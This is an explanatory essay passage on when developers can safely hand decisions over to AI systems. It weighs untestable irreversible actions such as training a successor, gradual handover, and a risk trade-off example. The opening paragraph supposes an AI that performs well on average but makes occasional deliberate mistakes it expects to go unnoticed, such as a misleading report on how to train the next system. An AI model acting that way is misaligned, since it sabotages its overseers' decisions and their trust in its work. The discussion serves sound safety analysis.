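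Another point in the discussion of Clymer's proposal was that a system could do well on average while occasionally making a deliberate mistake that it expected to get away with. One research report that recommended the wrong way to train the next system could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of a thousand good reports.

### Actions that nobody can rehearse

Some of the work Greenblatt has in mind is dangerous to try even once, such as training a more capable AI system or pressing a government to change its policy. Developers can ask a system for its plan and compare it with what experts would recommend, but they can't test the plan by carrying it out, because that would be the real decision. If they trained a dangerous successor, they couldn't undo the consequences. The hurricane model, by contrast, could make bad forecasts in a laboratory for years without hurting anyone.

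Developers can reduce the number of untested steps by handing over work gradually. People might keep the strategic decisions at first, while AI systems do research whose results are easier to judge. Each stage would provide some evidence about the next, as in Utah. But physicians in Utah can sample prescriptions of the same kind as those they leave to the system. The first time an AI system decides whether to build its own successor, there will be no earlier decisions of that kind to sample.

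Greenblatt would accept deferring once his best guess was that it was better than the alternatives, and he warns that deferring at that point could still be extremely risky if time is running out. Suppose an overseer puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent if she defers now. Another year of testing would cut that to 5 percent, but other developers' systems would have a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster during that year. She should wait, because the total risk is then about 8 percent. If the risk from other developers were 8 percent instead, waiting would bring the total to about 13 percent, and she should defer now. Changing her estimate of that risk by five percentage points reverses the decision, even though she has learned nothing new about her advisor.
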